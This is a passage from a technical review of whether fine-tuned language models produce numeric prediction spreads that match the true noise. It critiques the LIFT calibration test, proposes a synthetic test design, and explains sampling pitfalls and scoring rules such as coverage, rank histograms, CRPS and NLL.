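This criterion ignores the spread of the predicted distribution. At temperature 0, a model that puts almost all its probability on one number can score as well as a model with a realistic distribution. The validation loss would have reflected the difference, but Dinh and colleagues decided against using it because lower point error did not always come with lower loss. They attribute this to the fact that the loss doesn't account for how far a predicted number is from the true one.

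Because the selection was based on accuracy, nobody tuned the spread to match the noise, which makes the reported agreement more impressive. But selecting on accuracy does not ensure that the spread will be right on another data set, where ten passes might give the best point predictions and a distribution that is far too narrow.

### One input and no real data

All six calibration problems had a single input. With two inputs, the same 1,000 examples would cover a 20 by 20 square, with 2.5 per unit of area instead of 50 per unit of length. Learning the noise from neighbouring examples would be much harder.

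The paper's accuracy results suggest that the number of inputs matters. On the linear function, GPT-3's relative absolute error was 0.06 with one input, 0.19 with two, 1.18 with 50 and 2.14 with 100. An error above 1 is worse than always predicting the average. Dinh and colleagues list high-dimensional regression among the method's limitations, but they don't limit their conclusion that the models "can properly calibrate the predictions" to tasks with few inputs.

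They also measured accuracy on four real data sets, which covered medical insurance costs, power plant output, a servo mechanism and student grades. GPT-3 was the most accurate method on two and the second most accurate on the power plant data. They did not test the spread of the draws on any of the four. The calibration test also did not include gaps in the training data or inputs outside the range of that data, where a model has to rely on more than nearby examples.

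The noise pattern was also simple. In every problem, the noise increased linearly with x, so a model only had to learn that larger x means more scatter. A pattern that rose and fell several times would have been a harder test.

### Small inconsistencies in the description

The main text and the captions differ in a few details. For example, the main text describes the 103 test inputs as generated "uniformly", which could mean at random, while the GPT-3 figure's caption calls them evenly spaced. This difference hardly affects the result.

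More awkwardly, the same caption refers to GPT-J in the sentence on how Dinh and colleagues calculated the standard deviations, although the figure is supposed to show GPT-3. The next sentence and the appendix text both refer to GPT-3, so this is probably a slip. If it isn't, the figure adds no evidence about a second model. The other figure's caption doesn't help identify the model here, because it has only the word "GPT", even though the main text makes clear that those results are GPT-J's.

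### Why the result still counts

None of these weaknesses explains away the main observation that the spread grew with the noise. A model with one fixed spread could at best match the noise on average. In this test, a fixed spread with the correct overall variance would be about 1.15, which is nearly six times too wide at x = −8 and little more than half as wide as it should be at x = 10. On the plots it would be a flat line, which is easy to tell from the true noise, rising from 0 to 2, without computing a score.

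The result is also evidence against the worry that a model trained on one measurement per input will memorise the measurements. GPT-J was trained on each value at least twice if Dinh and colleagues followed their usual procedure, and perhaps ten times. A model that had memorised the values and copied the nearest one would have given almost the same answer in all 20 draws. Instead, the draws varied more where the data varied more. The models did this without a separate output for the noise, an instruction to estimate it or recalibration afterwards.

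The test suggests that ordinary fine-tuning taught two 2022-era models roughly how the size of the noise depends on x when there was one input, dense data and smoothly changing noise. It does not show how accurate the spread of the models' predictions was, or whether their prediction intervals had the right coverage.

### Has anyone repeated it?

A brief literature search found no repeat of this test on a later model, but may have missed one. GPT-J and GPT-3 are now several generations old, and even in 2022 nobody seems to have tested the calibration of the larger versions of GPT-3. Dinh and colleagues did compare the point errors of all four versions, and found the larger ones only slightly more accurate on the six functions.

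Some later studies come close to the LIFT test. *OmniPred* (2024) examines language models as general-purpose regressors. In one experiment, the training values came from standard benchmark functions with their signs flipped at random, so the correct distribution was known to have two peaks, and the model's samples reproduced both. The paper also compares the standard deviation of the samples with the model's actual errors, and finds that larger spreads tend to go with larger errors. The LIFT test checked the size of the spreads as well as their order, but this comparison uses rank correlation, which would be the same even if every spread were ten times too small.

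Baldelli and colleagues compared draws from newer chat models with a known distribution, but their prompts stated that distribution, so the models did not have to infer it from noisy measurements.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) is closer to LIFT in its training, because it covers models fine-tuned to predict measured properties of materials, such as the band gap, which helps determine how well a material conducts electricity. The study tracks the entropy of the responses, or how varied they are, before and after fine-tuning. For band gaps, entropy rose by 99% in GPT-4o and fell by 92% in Zephyr-7B, although fine-tuning generally made predictions more accurate. According to the paper, entropy here reflects how consistently a model formats its numbers rather than how confident it is. If so, these changes don't show whether the spread of the predicted values became more or less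 realistic.

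## How should the comparison with noisy observations be set up?

The comparison is easiest to interpret on artificial data, where the tester knows the right spread at every input. The tester picks a function and a noise pattern, generates training examples, fine-tunes a model on them and samples it repeatedly at new inputs. The tester then compares the samples with the known noise and with fresh observations. The test can be run with little compute. Park and colleagues ran theirs on a model with only half a billion parameters.

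### A function and four noise patterns

A suitable function is f(x) = 50 + 8 sin(x/2), with x between −10 and 10. Adding 50 keeps nearly every measurement between 35 and 65, so all answers have two digits before the decimal point and no minus sign. The curve passes through 50 at x = −6.28, 0 and 6.28, so we can compare inputs that have the same average but different noise. Its slope reaches 4 at x = 0, so if a model mistakes slope for noise, the error will be visible there.

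With a single noise pattern, such as LIFT's rising noise, a model could match the spread by habit. Four patterns make such luck unlikely:

| Pattern | Standard deviation of the noise | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 + 0.06x | A model with the same spread everywhere |
| Falling | 1 − 0.06x | A model that always spreads more at larger x |
| Constant | 1 | A model that varies its spread for no reason |
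| Two peaks | 1 | A model that always produces a bell curve |

In the two-peaked case, half the measurements scatter around f(x) + 0.96 and half around f(x) − 0.96, each with a standard deviation of 0.28. The overall standard deviation is exactly 1, but only about 5% of the measurements lie within 0.5 of f(x), compared with 38% for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The noise stays above zero in every pattern because the ratio of spread to noise is meaningless when the noise is zero.

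Park and colleagues put two peaks and input-dependent noise into the same data set, which makes the task harder but also makes a failure harder to diagnose. They report point error and rank correlation for it, and neither measures whether the spread is the right size.

### Training examples

For each pattern, the tester draws 1,000 values of x at random and generates one measurement for each. The values need three decimal places. With two, there are only 2,001 possible values, so about 250 pairs of examples would have the same x, giving the model repeated measurements to learn from. Three decimal places reduce this to about 25 pairs.

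Two decimals are enough for y. Rounding to steps of size h adds about h²/12 to the variance, which is negligible for steps of 0.01. Rounding to whole numbers would raise the noise's standard deviation from 0.4 to about 0.49. The model learns from the rounded values, so their standard deviation is the right one to compare with.

Another 200 examples serve to decide when training should stop. The criterion should be the loss on these examples rather than LIFT's point error.

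Test prompts must have the same form as training prompts, and software can break this match without warning. For example, the basic generation function in vLLM, a program for running language models, does not add a model's chat template (the fixed markup around each message), according to vLLM's *Quickstart*. A model fine-tuned with the template and queried without it gets prompts unlike any in its training data.

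Open-weight models are now the practical choice. OpenAI stopped offering fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with all their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, after which nobody could repeat a test on them.

Testing at least two base models is worthwhile because fine-tuning can affect them differently. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, fine-tuning on the dielectric constant (a measure of how a material responds to an electric field) raised the entropy of the answers by 480% in Llama-3-70B and lowered it by 50% in Llama-3-8B. Entropy is a poor measure of numeric spread, as noted above, but the difference shows that a result from one model size may not hold for another.

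### Where to query the model

The model then answers at 101 grid inputs, from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2. Even spacing makes it easy to see whether the spread is wrong only in some regions, such as where the curve is steep. The tester removes any training example whose input matches a grid point.

Sampling at some training inputs as well as on the grid also helps to expose memorised answers, because at a training input the model may reproduce the value it saw. A spread of 0.3 at the training inputs and 1 on the grid would mean that the model has memorised individual measurements without losing the general pattern.

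If the model copies the values of neighbouring examples, the grid spread may be wrong too. One can check for copying by counting how often a draw exactly matches one of the ten nearest training values. When the noise has standard deviation 1 and answers have two decimals, about 3% of draws would match by chance. Dinh and colleagues noticed that their models tended to repeat training values when predicting outside the range of the training data.

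With 1,000 training inputs, a grid point is on average only 0.01 from the nearest one. The grid therefore tests whether the model has learned the noise from nearby training points, which is the easiest case. Park and colleagues also tested inputs between 6 and 10, beyond the region they treat as interpolation. Results from such regions, or from a gap left in the training data, should be scored separately, because the model cannot learn from the training data how large the noise is there.

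### One prompt for each draw

Each draw must start from the same prompt, with no earlier draws in it. Asking for 100 numbers in one response would be quicker, but each number would depend on the ones before it. The model also learned to give one number per prompt, so a request for a list would be unlike the prompts it was trained on.

Studies of general models not fine-tuned for the task show that results depend on how the samples are drawn. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 named distributions, first as a list and then in separate calls. The median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions when generating lists, but 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution when called separately for each number. The models could partly correct a list as they generated it, so a list can make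 a model look better calibrated than its individual predictions are.

Lists have other faults. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models often returned the wrong number of values, and that the first number in lists of normally distributed numbers always fell within a very small range. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) limited lists to ten numbers because smaller models became repetitive in longer ones. They found that independent draws generally came closer to the target than lists did, whereas Zhao and colleagues did not. This may be because Renda and colleagues mostly used models without chat training and put examples in the prompt.

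The tester can get independent draws without sending 100 separate requests. The Transformers library has a setting that returns several independently computed outputs for one prompt, according to Hugging Face's *Generation* page. If the tester does send separate requests, using the same random seed for all of them may make every draw the same.

### Settings that narrow the draws

The draws can be too narrow even if the model's probabilities are right, because many programs alter the probabilities before sampling. Besides temperature, the usual settings that do this are top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

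Default sampling settings are easy to overlook. Transformers does not sample unless the user turns sampling on, and then it applies a top-k of 50 unless the user changes it. Many models also come with a file of recommended settings, which vLLM applies by default. For Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the file sets temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9, as Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* shows.

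Sampling with a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6 would invalidate the test. Suppose a model writes one digit per token and has correctly learned that the target at some input is normally distributed with mean 54.3 and standard deviation 1. When the model picks the second digit, a top-p of 0.9 removes every number below 52 and every number from 56 upwards. It also slightly trims the choices for later digits. The standard deviation of the samples falls to about 0.83, or to about 0.62 if the temperature is also set to 0.6, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model is overconfident.

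A top-k of 50 does no harm if there are only ten digit tokens, but some vocabularies have a token for every three-digit number. With such a vocabulary, if the answers are whole numbers around 500 with a standard deviation of 25, top-k sampling keeps only the 50 most likely values, and the standard deviation drops to about 13.5.

The tester should therefore turn sampling on, set temperature and top-p to 1, and disable top-k and any repetition penalty. In vLLM, the option generation_config="vllm" turns off the model creator's recommended sampling settings. Renda and colleagues found that removing such settings changed little in their list experiments, but most of those models were already far from the target distribution. Commercial services may not allow full control. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page, the supported settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning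 models.

Researchers with open weights can also calculate the probabilities of a model's answers directly instead of sampling. Renda and colleagues did this for each of the 100 strings from 0.00 to 0.99. Answers with two digits on each side of the decimal point have 10,000 possible strings, but many share their first digits. If each digit is a token, about 1,200 next-token calculations per input therefore give all the probabilities, apart from the probability of stopping after the last digit. The result has no sampling error, so it is a good check on the draws at a few inputs. Piskorz and colleagues describe repeated sampling as an imperfect and computationally demanding substitute for a model's actual distribution.

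### How many draws?

With n normally distributed draws, the typical relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(n − 1)). The table also gives the 95% confidence interval for the true spread, and the chance of seeing at least one outlier if one in every 1,000 of the model's answers is an outlier.

| Draws per input | Typical error | True spread, as a multiple of the estimate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 outlier |
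|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 0.76 to 1.46 | 2% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.88 to 1.16 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.96 to 1.05 | 63% |

With LIFT's 20 draws, an estimated spread of 1.0 at a single input is compatible with a true spread of 0.8 or 1.4. The estimates at about five of 101 inputs will also fall outside their 95% ranges by chance. One such point is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but several neighbouring points that are all too low suggest a real one.

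Twenty draws per input are enough to detect an error that is the same at every input. If a model's spread is 10% too small everywhere, the error will show clearly with 103 inputs, because the combined estimate has a typical error of only 16%/√103, or 1.6%. It is better to average the squared ratios of spread to noise and then take the square root than to average the ratios themselves. With 20 draws, averaging the ratios gives a result about 1.3% too low, because small samples slightly underestimate the standard deviation.

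One hundred draws per input is a reasonable standard for the whole grid. It gives an error of 7% at each input and 0.7% overall. A thousand draws at five or ten inputs can show the shape of the distribution and any rare outliers.

### Unreadable and extreme answers

A fixed rule should decide which outputs count as numbers. It could require two digits, a decimal point, two more digits and the end marker. Renda and colleagues report the share of valid outputs separately from the distribution of those outputs, which works well here too. The tester discards each invalid output, draws again with the same settings, and records how often this happened at each input. Replacing invalid outputs with the training average, as LIFT did for ordinary predictions, could greatly inflate the spread.

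Another option is to block every token that would make the answer invalid, but this can produce a different distribution from discarding invalid answers. For example, suppose that half of a model's answers start with 4 and half with 5, and that a fifth of those starting with 4 turn into words. Discarding the invalid answers leaves 44% of the valid ones starting with 4, while blocking the words keeps the share at 50%. Both figures are valid, but they describe different distributions, so the tester has to state which method produced the draws.

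Some draws are valid numbers but wildly wrong because the model picked an unlikely first digit. Even one such draw in a hundred can make the standard deviation several times larger, but it barely changes the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. For a normal distribution, dividing this distance by 1.35 gives the standard deviation, and a few outliers barely affect the result.

This robust estimate needs about 2.7 times as many draws for the same precision, and the conversion fails for other shapes. In the two-peaked pattern it gives 1.42, although the standard deviation is 1. The tester should therefore compare the estimate with the same measure calculated from the true distribution or from a large set of fresh observations.

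It is best to report both measures and to keep the outliers in the data. A large gap between the two may mean that most draws are fine but rare ones are not. Such draws can also spoil point predictions. When Song and Bahri averaged a model's draws to get a prediction, taking more draws increased the error because it raised the chance of including an extreme one.

### Comparing with the truth and with new data

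At each grid input, the tester divides the spread of the draws by σ(x) and plots the result against x. The tester also plots the mean of the draws minus f(x) to show errors in the centre.

Fresh observations test both at once, along with the shape of the distribution. They come from the same formula as the training data but are new to the model, and the tester can easily generate 20 at each grid input. With 99 draws from the model, the interval from the fifth lowest to the fifth highest contains a new observation exactly 90% of the time if the model's distribution is right, which makes 99 more convenient than 100. The same is true of the full range of 19 draws. With 2,020 fresh observations across the grid, the measured coverage is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of the true value.

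### When the noise itself has to be estimated

With real data, σ(x) is unknown, and each input often has only one observation. A tester may also want to estimate the noise in artificial data, to check a method before using it elsewhere. Dividing the x axis into bins and calculating the standard deviation of y in each counts the function's change across the bin as noise.

The extra variance is b²w²/12, where b is the slope and w is the bin width, as it is for a model that pools examples along a slope. Near x = 0 the slope is 4, so a bin of width 1 adds 1.33 to the variance. The true noise standard deviation of 1 then appears as √(1 + 1.33), or 1.53.

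This problem is especially serious here because the model and the binned data can share the same error. A model that pools too widely and has a spread of 1.5 would match the binned data almost perfectly, while a model with the correct spread of 1 would seem badly overconfident.

Narrower bins reduce the problem but contain fewer points. The alternatives below use the same 1,000 training examples (about 50 per unit of x), except the last, which needs new measurements.

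| Method near x = 0 | Average estimate (true noise is 1) | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bins of width 1 | 1.53 | 10% |
| Bins of width 0.25 | 1.04 | 21% |
| Residuals from the true curve, bins of width 1 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Differences between neighbours, bins of width 1 | 1.00 | 12% |
| 20 repeated measurements at one input | 1.00 | 16% |

Residuals are the measurements minus a fitted curve. They work as well as the table suggests only if the curve is good. If the curve is typically off by 0.5, the noise estimate rises to 1.12. If it is so flexible that it follows the noise, the estimate is too low. For example, a curve with 200 adjustable parameters fitted to 1,000 points would give about 0.89. Calculating each residual from a curve fitted without that point avoids this underestimate. The curve should not be the language model's own average prediction, because the model's errors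 would then count as noise and could make an excessive spread in its predictions look right.

The tester can estimate the noise variance from neighbouring examples without fitting a curve. To do this, the tester sorts the examples by x, subtracts each y from the next, squares the differences, averages them and halves the result. Neighbouring inputs are so close here that even a slope of 4 adds little to the differences. With several input variables or sparse data, neighbours are farther apart, so the slope inflates the estimate.

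Repeated measurements at the same input are the safest method because they require no assumption about f. They may be expensive in a laboratory, but 20 repeats at each of a few inputs can show whether a cheaper method works. The repeats belong only in the test data, since training on them would make the task easier than the one under study.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

Taking more draws describes one fine-tuned model more precisely, but another training run may give different results. Even a method that knew f and the shape of the noise could estimate the overall noise level from 1,000 training measurements only to within about 2.2%, so an unusual training sample alone could explain why a model's spread is 2% too large.

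Park and colleagues repeated their evaluation with five random seeds, which averages out random variation in the draws but not in the training. To average out both, the tester can generate new training data and fine-tune again at least five times for each noise pattern. Five runs give only a rough idea of how much the results vary, but they can show whether a fault recurs.

Each run needs its own ratio of spread to noise, because combining the draws from all runs would add the differences between the models' centres to the measured spread. For example, if each model has the correct spread of 1 and their centres have a standard deviation of 0.4, the combined draws have a spread of 1.08.

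Five runs for each combination of four noise patterns and two base models make 40 fine-tuned models. Taking 99 draws from each model at each of 101 grid inputs gives about 400,000 draws. With one token per digit, each answer takes six tokens including the end marker, so the whole test requires generating about 2.4 million tokens.

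## Which scores show whether the spread is right?

No single score can distinguish a wrong width from a wrong centre or a wrong shape, so a test needs several scores that miss different errors. In the formulas below, d₁ to d_K are the K draws at one input, m is their mean, s is their standard deviation, y is a new observation and σ is the standard deviation of the true noise. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use normal noise with σ = 1 and a model that predicts a normal distribution.

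### Spread divided by noise

The most direct score is the ratio

r = s/σ, where s² = Σ(d_k − m)² / (K − 1).

A ratio of 0.8 means the spread is 20% too small at that input. The score measures only width, so it misses errors in the centre and the shape. It also requires a known or well-estimated σ.

A single ratio for the whole grid can hide large errors. If r is 0.6 at half the inputs and 1.28 at the other half, the average of r² is 1, although the spread is wrong everywhere. These errors don't cancel in the average of |ln r|, which is 0.38 here, so the spread is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.46. Even for a correct model, this average is above zero because s is estimated from a limited number of draws. It is about 0.06 with 100 draws per input and 0.13 with 20.

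### How many new observations fall inside the interval?

Coverage is the number of new observations inside their intervals, divided by the number of observations. If the draws and the observation come from the same distribution, the interval from the j-th lowest to the j-th highest draw contains the observation with probability

(K + 1 − 2j) / (K + 1).

With K = 99 draws and j = 5, the interval from the jth smallest to the jth largest draw contains a new observation from the same distribution 90% of the time, whatever the distribution's shape. The interval m ± 1.645s would also contain 90% of new observations if m and s were the true mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, but it contains only about 87.5% when they are estimated from 20 normal draws.

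If the spread is 0.8 times the true noise, a normal 90% interval covers about 81% of observations. With 100 fresh observations, the standard error of a 90% coverage rate is 3 percentage points, so the expected 9-point shortfall is about three standard errors. A spread of 0.9 times the noise gives 86% coverage, and detecting that reliably takes closer to 1,000 observations. The 3-point figure applies when the observations come from many inputs. If all 100 share one set of 99 draws, chance variation in the interval raises the standard error to about 4.2 points.

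An interval that is too wide can have the right coverage even when its centre is wrong. If the centre is too high by 1 and the spread is 1.39, the 90% interval still covers 90% of observations, but the 50% interval covers only 45%, and nearly all the observations outside the 90% interval fall below it. It therefore helps to check coverage at two levels and count the misses on each side separately. Park and colleagues summarise coverage as an error for which zero is best. The direction of that error should also be reported, because coverage of 81% and 99% are equally far from 90%, but the first calls for wider intervals and the second for narrower ones.

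### Where a new observation ranks among the draws

The rank of an observation is one plus the number of draws below it. If K draws come from the correct distribution, all K + 1 ranks are equally likely. With 20 draws, the observation therefore falls outside the range of the draws 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. With 12 draws, it should fall inside the range 85% of the time, but Park and colleagues report 54% for their best training method on one data set.

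A rank histogram counts how often each rank occurs. Weather forecasters use it to check sets of simulations, which they call ensembles. The outermost bars reveal the most common faults:

| Model | Observation below all 20 draws | Observation above all 20 draws | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.8% | 4.8% | Flat |
| Spread 0.8 | 8.3% | 8.3% | U-shaped |
| Spread 1.25 | 2.3% | 2.3% | Humped in the middle |
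| Centre too low by 0.5 | 1.7% | 11.2% | Sloping up to the right |

With 2,020 fresh observations, each bar should contain 96, give or take 10. When an observation equals one of the draws, which happens often with whole numbers, the tester should break the tie at random.

Each of these shapes can have more than one cause. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that a U-shape can come from a bias that varies between cases, and that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram. For example, suppose a model has the right spread everywhere, but its centre is 0.5 too low at half the inputs and 0.5 too high at the other half. Each outer bar then contains 6.4% of the observations, which looks like a slight lack of spread. According to *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010), correlated draws also distort the histogram. This is another reason to use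 a separate prompt for each draw.

### Predicted spread against actual error

On real data, testers rarely know σ, but they can compare the spread with the size of the model's errors. To apply the condition that Levi and colleagues propose, the tester sorts the cases by predicted spread, divides them into equal bins and compares two quantities in each:

RMV = √(average of s²), RMSE = √(average of (y − m)²).

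The expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE, is the average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

In an experiment by Levi and colleagues, this comparison exposed spreads that were random, even though their overall coverage was almost perfect after recalibration. Its weakness is that RMSE also includes errors in the centre. If the correct spread is 1, a model with the right centre but a spread of 0.8 has an RMSE of 1, while a model with the right spread but a centre that is off by 0.75 has an RMSE of √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. Both have a ratio of spread to error of 0.8 and an ENCE of 0.25, and their 90% intervals cover about 81% of observations. These scores therefore don't distinguish a biased mean from too little spread. The signed average of m − y does, if the bias has the same direction throughout the bin.

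Using few draws distorts the comparison because the mean of K draws has its own sampling error, which raises the expected squared error of a correct model from σ² to σ²(1 + 1/K). *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) gives a correction that amounts to multiplying the ratio of spread to error by √((K + 1)/K) when s is calculated as above. With 20 draws, this raises the ratio by about 2.5%.

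Sorting the inputs by their estimated spread, s, causes the other problem. Suppose a model has a constant, correct spread of 1, and the tester estimates it from 20 draws per input. The lowest of ten bins then contains inputs where s is small by chance, about 0.7 on average, but the errors there are no smaller than elsewhere. This gives an ENCE of about 0.14 even though the model's spread is correct. The tester can avoid this by sorting on the spread of half the draws and calculating RMV from the other half.

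Some studies report only the correlation between spread and absolute error. This is weaker evidence than a calibration check because it ignores the overall size of the spreads. Its value is also hard to interpret. If the standard deviation of the noise rises evenly from 0.4 to 1.6 across the inputs, even a perfect model has a correlation of only about 0.40, because a single error is a poor estimate of the size of the noise.

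### Scores for the whole distribution

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number based on the outcome. It is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Coverage does not have this property, since a forecast that ignores the input can have perfect overall coverage. Negative log-likelihood and CRPS are strictly proper for the distributions considered here.

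The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability or density that the model gives to the observation. A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate it as in training, but on new observations. The result depends on how many decimals the values have. Adding log h, where h is the rounding step, approximately converts it to a density score. With two decimals, h is 0.01, and the best possible average changes from 6.02 to 1.42.

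A tester who has only draws must assume a shape. As the documentation of the scoringrules software explains in *Ensemble forecasts*, a finite set of draws has no density between its values. A common choice is to fit a normal distribution, which gives

NLL = ½ log(2π) + log s + (y − m)² / (2s²).

NLL rises sharply when an observation falls far outside the predicted spread. An observation 3 units from the centre scores 5.4 if the spread is 1, but 18.2 if the spread is 0.5. NLL therefore detects overconfidence well, but a few outliers can dominate the average.

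CRPS is less sensitive to outliers and needs no assumption about shape. For K draws, its usual formula is

CRPS = (1/K) Σ |d_k − y| − (1/(2K²)) Σ Σ |d_k − d_l|,

where the double sum covers all ordered pairs. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the observation. The second subtracts half the average distance between draws, so that a spread matching the noise scores better than no spread at all. If the draws are 9, 10 and 12 and the observation is 11, the first term is 4/3. The distances between draws add up to 12 over the ordered pairs, so the second term is 12/18, and the CRPS is 0.67, in the same units as y.

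CRPS alone is a weak test of the spread. If outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, a model that predicts this distribution correctly has an expected CRPS of 0.564. Reducing the predicted standard deviation from 1 to 0.8 raises this by only about 1%, while moving the predicted mean by 0.4 raises it by 8%. Most of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from the accuracy of their predicted means.

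Park and colleagues' results illustrate this. On APPS, a data set for predicting the memory use of programs, the predictive standard deviation was 2,070 bytes for an ordinarily fine-tuned model and 0.002 bytes for a model trained to minimise squared error, whose draws were practically identical. After rescaling, their CRPS values were 0.071 and 0.072 respectively. Both models had average errors of almost 30,000 bytes, so even the wider spread made little difference to the score.

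### Dividing by K² or by K(K − 1)

The usual CRPS formula slightly favours draws whose spread is too narrow. Its double sum includes the distance of each draw from itself, which is always zero, so its estimate of the average distance between independent draws is too small, on average (K − 1)/K of the true value. Dividing by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K² removes the bias. In the example with three draws, the second term becomes 12/12, and the CRPS falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

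Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the draws come from the same distribution as the observation. To show why a proper score may not be fair, he uses an event with a probability of 1/4 and a forecast that is a single draw, 1 for yes or 0 for no, scored by its squared difference from the outcome. A forecaster who draws from the correct distribution gets an average of 3/8, while one who always answers 0 gets 1/4, which is better. This happens because the draw is scored as if it were the forecast probability, and a constant 0 is closer to the true probability on average than a random draw of 0 or 1.

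NLL with a fitted normal distribution has the opposite bias. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, show that it favours draws that are too wide, because a small sample sometimes has a very low standard deviation by chance and then incurs a huge penalty. They derive a corrected version for normal draws. The table shows which true spread would get the best expected score when the noise is 1:

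| Draws per input | CRPS with K² | CRPS with K(K − 1) | NLL of a fitted normal, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1 | 1.01 |

The bias matters most when a tester uses the score to choose between models or tune a setting, because with 20 draws, a model whose spread is 9% too small would score better than one with the correct spread.

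The K² version can still be a good choice in other settings. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on a global weather model, uses it partly because it measures the quality of the forecasts users receive, which contain a limited number of simulations. The paper also notes that the correction requires independent simulations, which its own are not, and that the two versions differ little with about 50 simulations.

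Separate draws from a language model at the same input are independent, so the K(K − 1) version suits a test of the model's own distribution. The draws are no longer independent if someone adjusts each one using the mean of the whole set. Roberts shows that choosing such an adjustment to minimise the K(K − 1) score makes small sets too wide, even if their spread was correct before.

### When the standard deviation is right but the shape is wrong

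With artificial data, a tester can compare the draws directly with the known distribution. The error measure that Baldelli and colleagues used for their chat models is a rescaled version of the Wasserstein distance,

W = (1/K) Σ |d₍k₎ − Q((k − 0.5)/K)|,

where d₍k₎ is the k-th lowest draw and Q(p) is the true p-quantile. If only the centre is wrong, W is the size of the shift. If only the spread of a normal distribution is wrong, W is about 0.8 times the error in the spread. Like CRPS, it therefore mixes errors in the centre with errors in the width. It also needs many draws, because even a correct model typically scores about 0.13 with 100 draws and 0.04 with 1,000.

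The two-peaked pattern from the test design shows why a score for shape is necessary. The last row of the table gives the scores for a model that predicts a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as that pattern, alongside models with more common faults. The values assume unlimited draws and observations, and the last three columns show how much worse each model scores than the true distribution.

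| Model | Spread ÷ noise | 50% interval covers | 90% interval covers | Spread ÷ error | Extra NLL | Extra CRPS | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 50% | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Spread 0.8 | 0.8 | 41% | 81% | 0.8 | 0.06 | 1% | 0.16 |
| Spread 1.25 | 1.25 | 60% | 96% | 1.25 | 0.04 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Centre off by 0.75 | 1 | 39% | 81% | 0.8 | 0.28 | 27% | 0.75 |
| Bell curve, two-peaked truth | 1 | 15% | 99% | 1 | 0.58 | 6% | 0.33 |

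Both ratios are perfect for the bell curve, even though it puts most of its probability where observations are rare. The coverage of the 50% interval shows this fault most clearly. A rank histogram would also show it, as two humps with a deep dip between them. NLL rises sharply here, but only if the tester calculates it from the token probabilities or otherwise estimates the real shape of the model's distribution. If the model's draws had two peaks, fitting a normal distribution to them would remove the feature being tested.

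### How averages hide local errors

Most of these scores average over inputs, so opposite errors can cancel. For example, 90% intervals that cover 81% of observations for negative x and 99% for positive x have the correct coverage overall if half the observations fall on each side. Roberts likewise notes that an average spread-to-error ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for reliable forecasts.

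*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) gives evidence that such cancellation is common in language models, though on tasks with right and wrong answers rather than numerical predictions. The evidence comes from 12 models on four benchmarks, including medical exam questions and predictions of which of two responses people preferred. The method learns to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the difference between correctness and confidence among neighbours. This reveals regions where a model is overconfident or underconfident, without the need to define groups in advance.

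In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse of these two regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. In those 18 cases, the worse region contained an average of 41% of the test examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the errors on held-out examples, so the method is unlikely to have merely found patterns in noise. But some models were overconfident to a similar degree almost everywhere.

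The result doesn't show how often numeric predictions have this fault, but the method might work for them too, because whether an observation falls inside its 90% interval is also a yes/no outcome, with a stated probability of 0.9.

With a single numeric input, dividing the grid into blocks is enough to check coverage across its range. Ten blocks would each contain about 200 of the 2,020 fresh observations, so the standard error of a block's coverage would be about 2 percentage points. A gap of 9 points would be obvious. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated model has roughly a 37% chance of having at least one of the ten blocks off by more than two standard errors.

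### A minimum set of scores

For artificial data, a report should include at least:

- a plot of s/σ and m − f(x) against x, with the average of |ln(s/σ)|;
- coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals, overall and in about ten blocks of x, with misses above and below counted separately;
- CRPS with division by K(K − 1), next to the CRPS of the true distribution on the same observations.

The plot separates errors in width from errors in the centre, the 50% interval helps to catch a wrong shape, and CRPS lets you compare the model with other methods. All three can use the same 99 draws per input. If token probabilities are available, adding NLL takes little extra compute and captures information the draws may miss, such as a very low probability for values that do occur.

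For real data, σ and f(x) are unknown, so the tester replaces the plot with the binned comparison of spread and error and the average signed error in each bin. The tester should base the coverage blocks on differences that matter to users, such as the type of material or program, and choose them before looking at the results.

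## What do tests on real data and newer models show?

On real data, nobody knows the true noise σ(x), so a tester can't divide the model's spread by it. Some researchers estimate the noise from cases with identical inputs, some plot the draws next to the observed values, and others go back to artificial data. Many of the results are encouraging, but they rarely establish whether the spread is the right size.

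### Noise on Google's computer clusters

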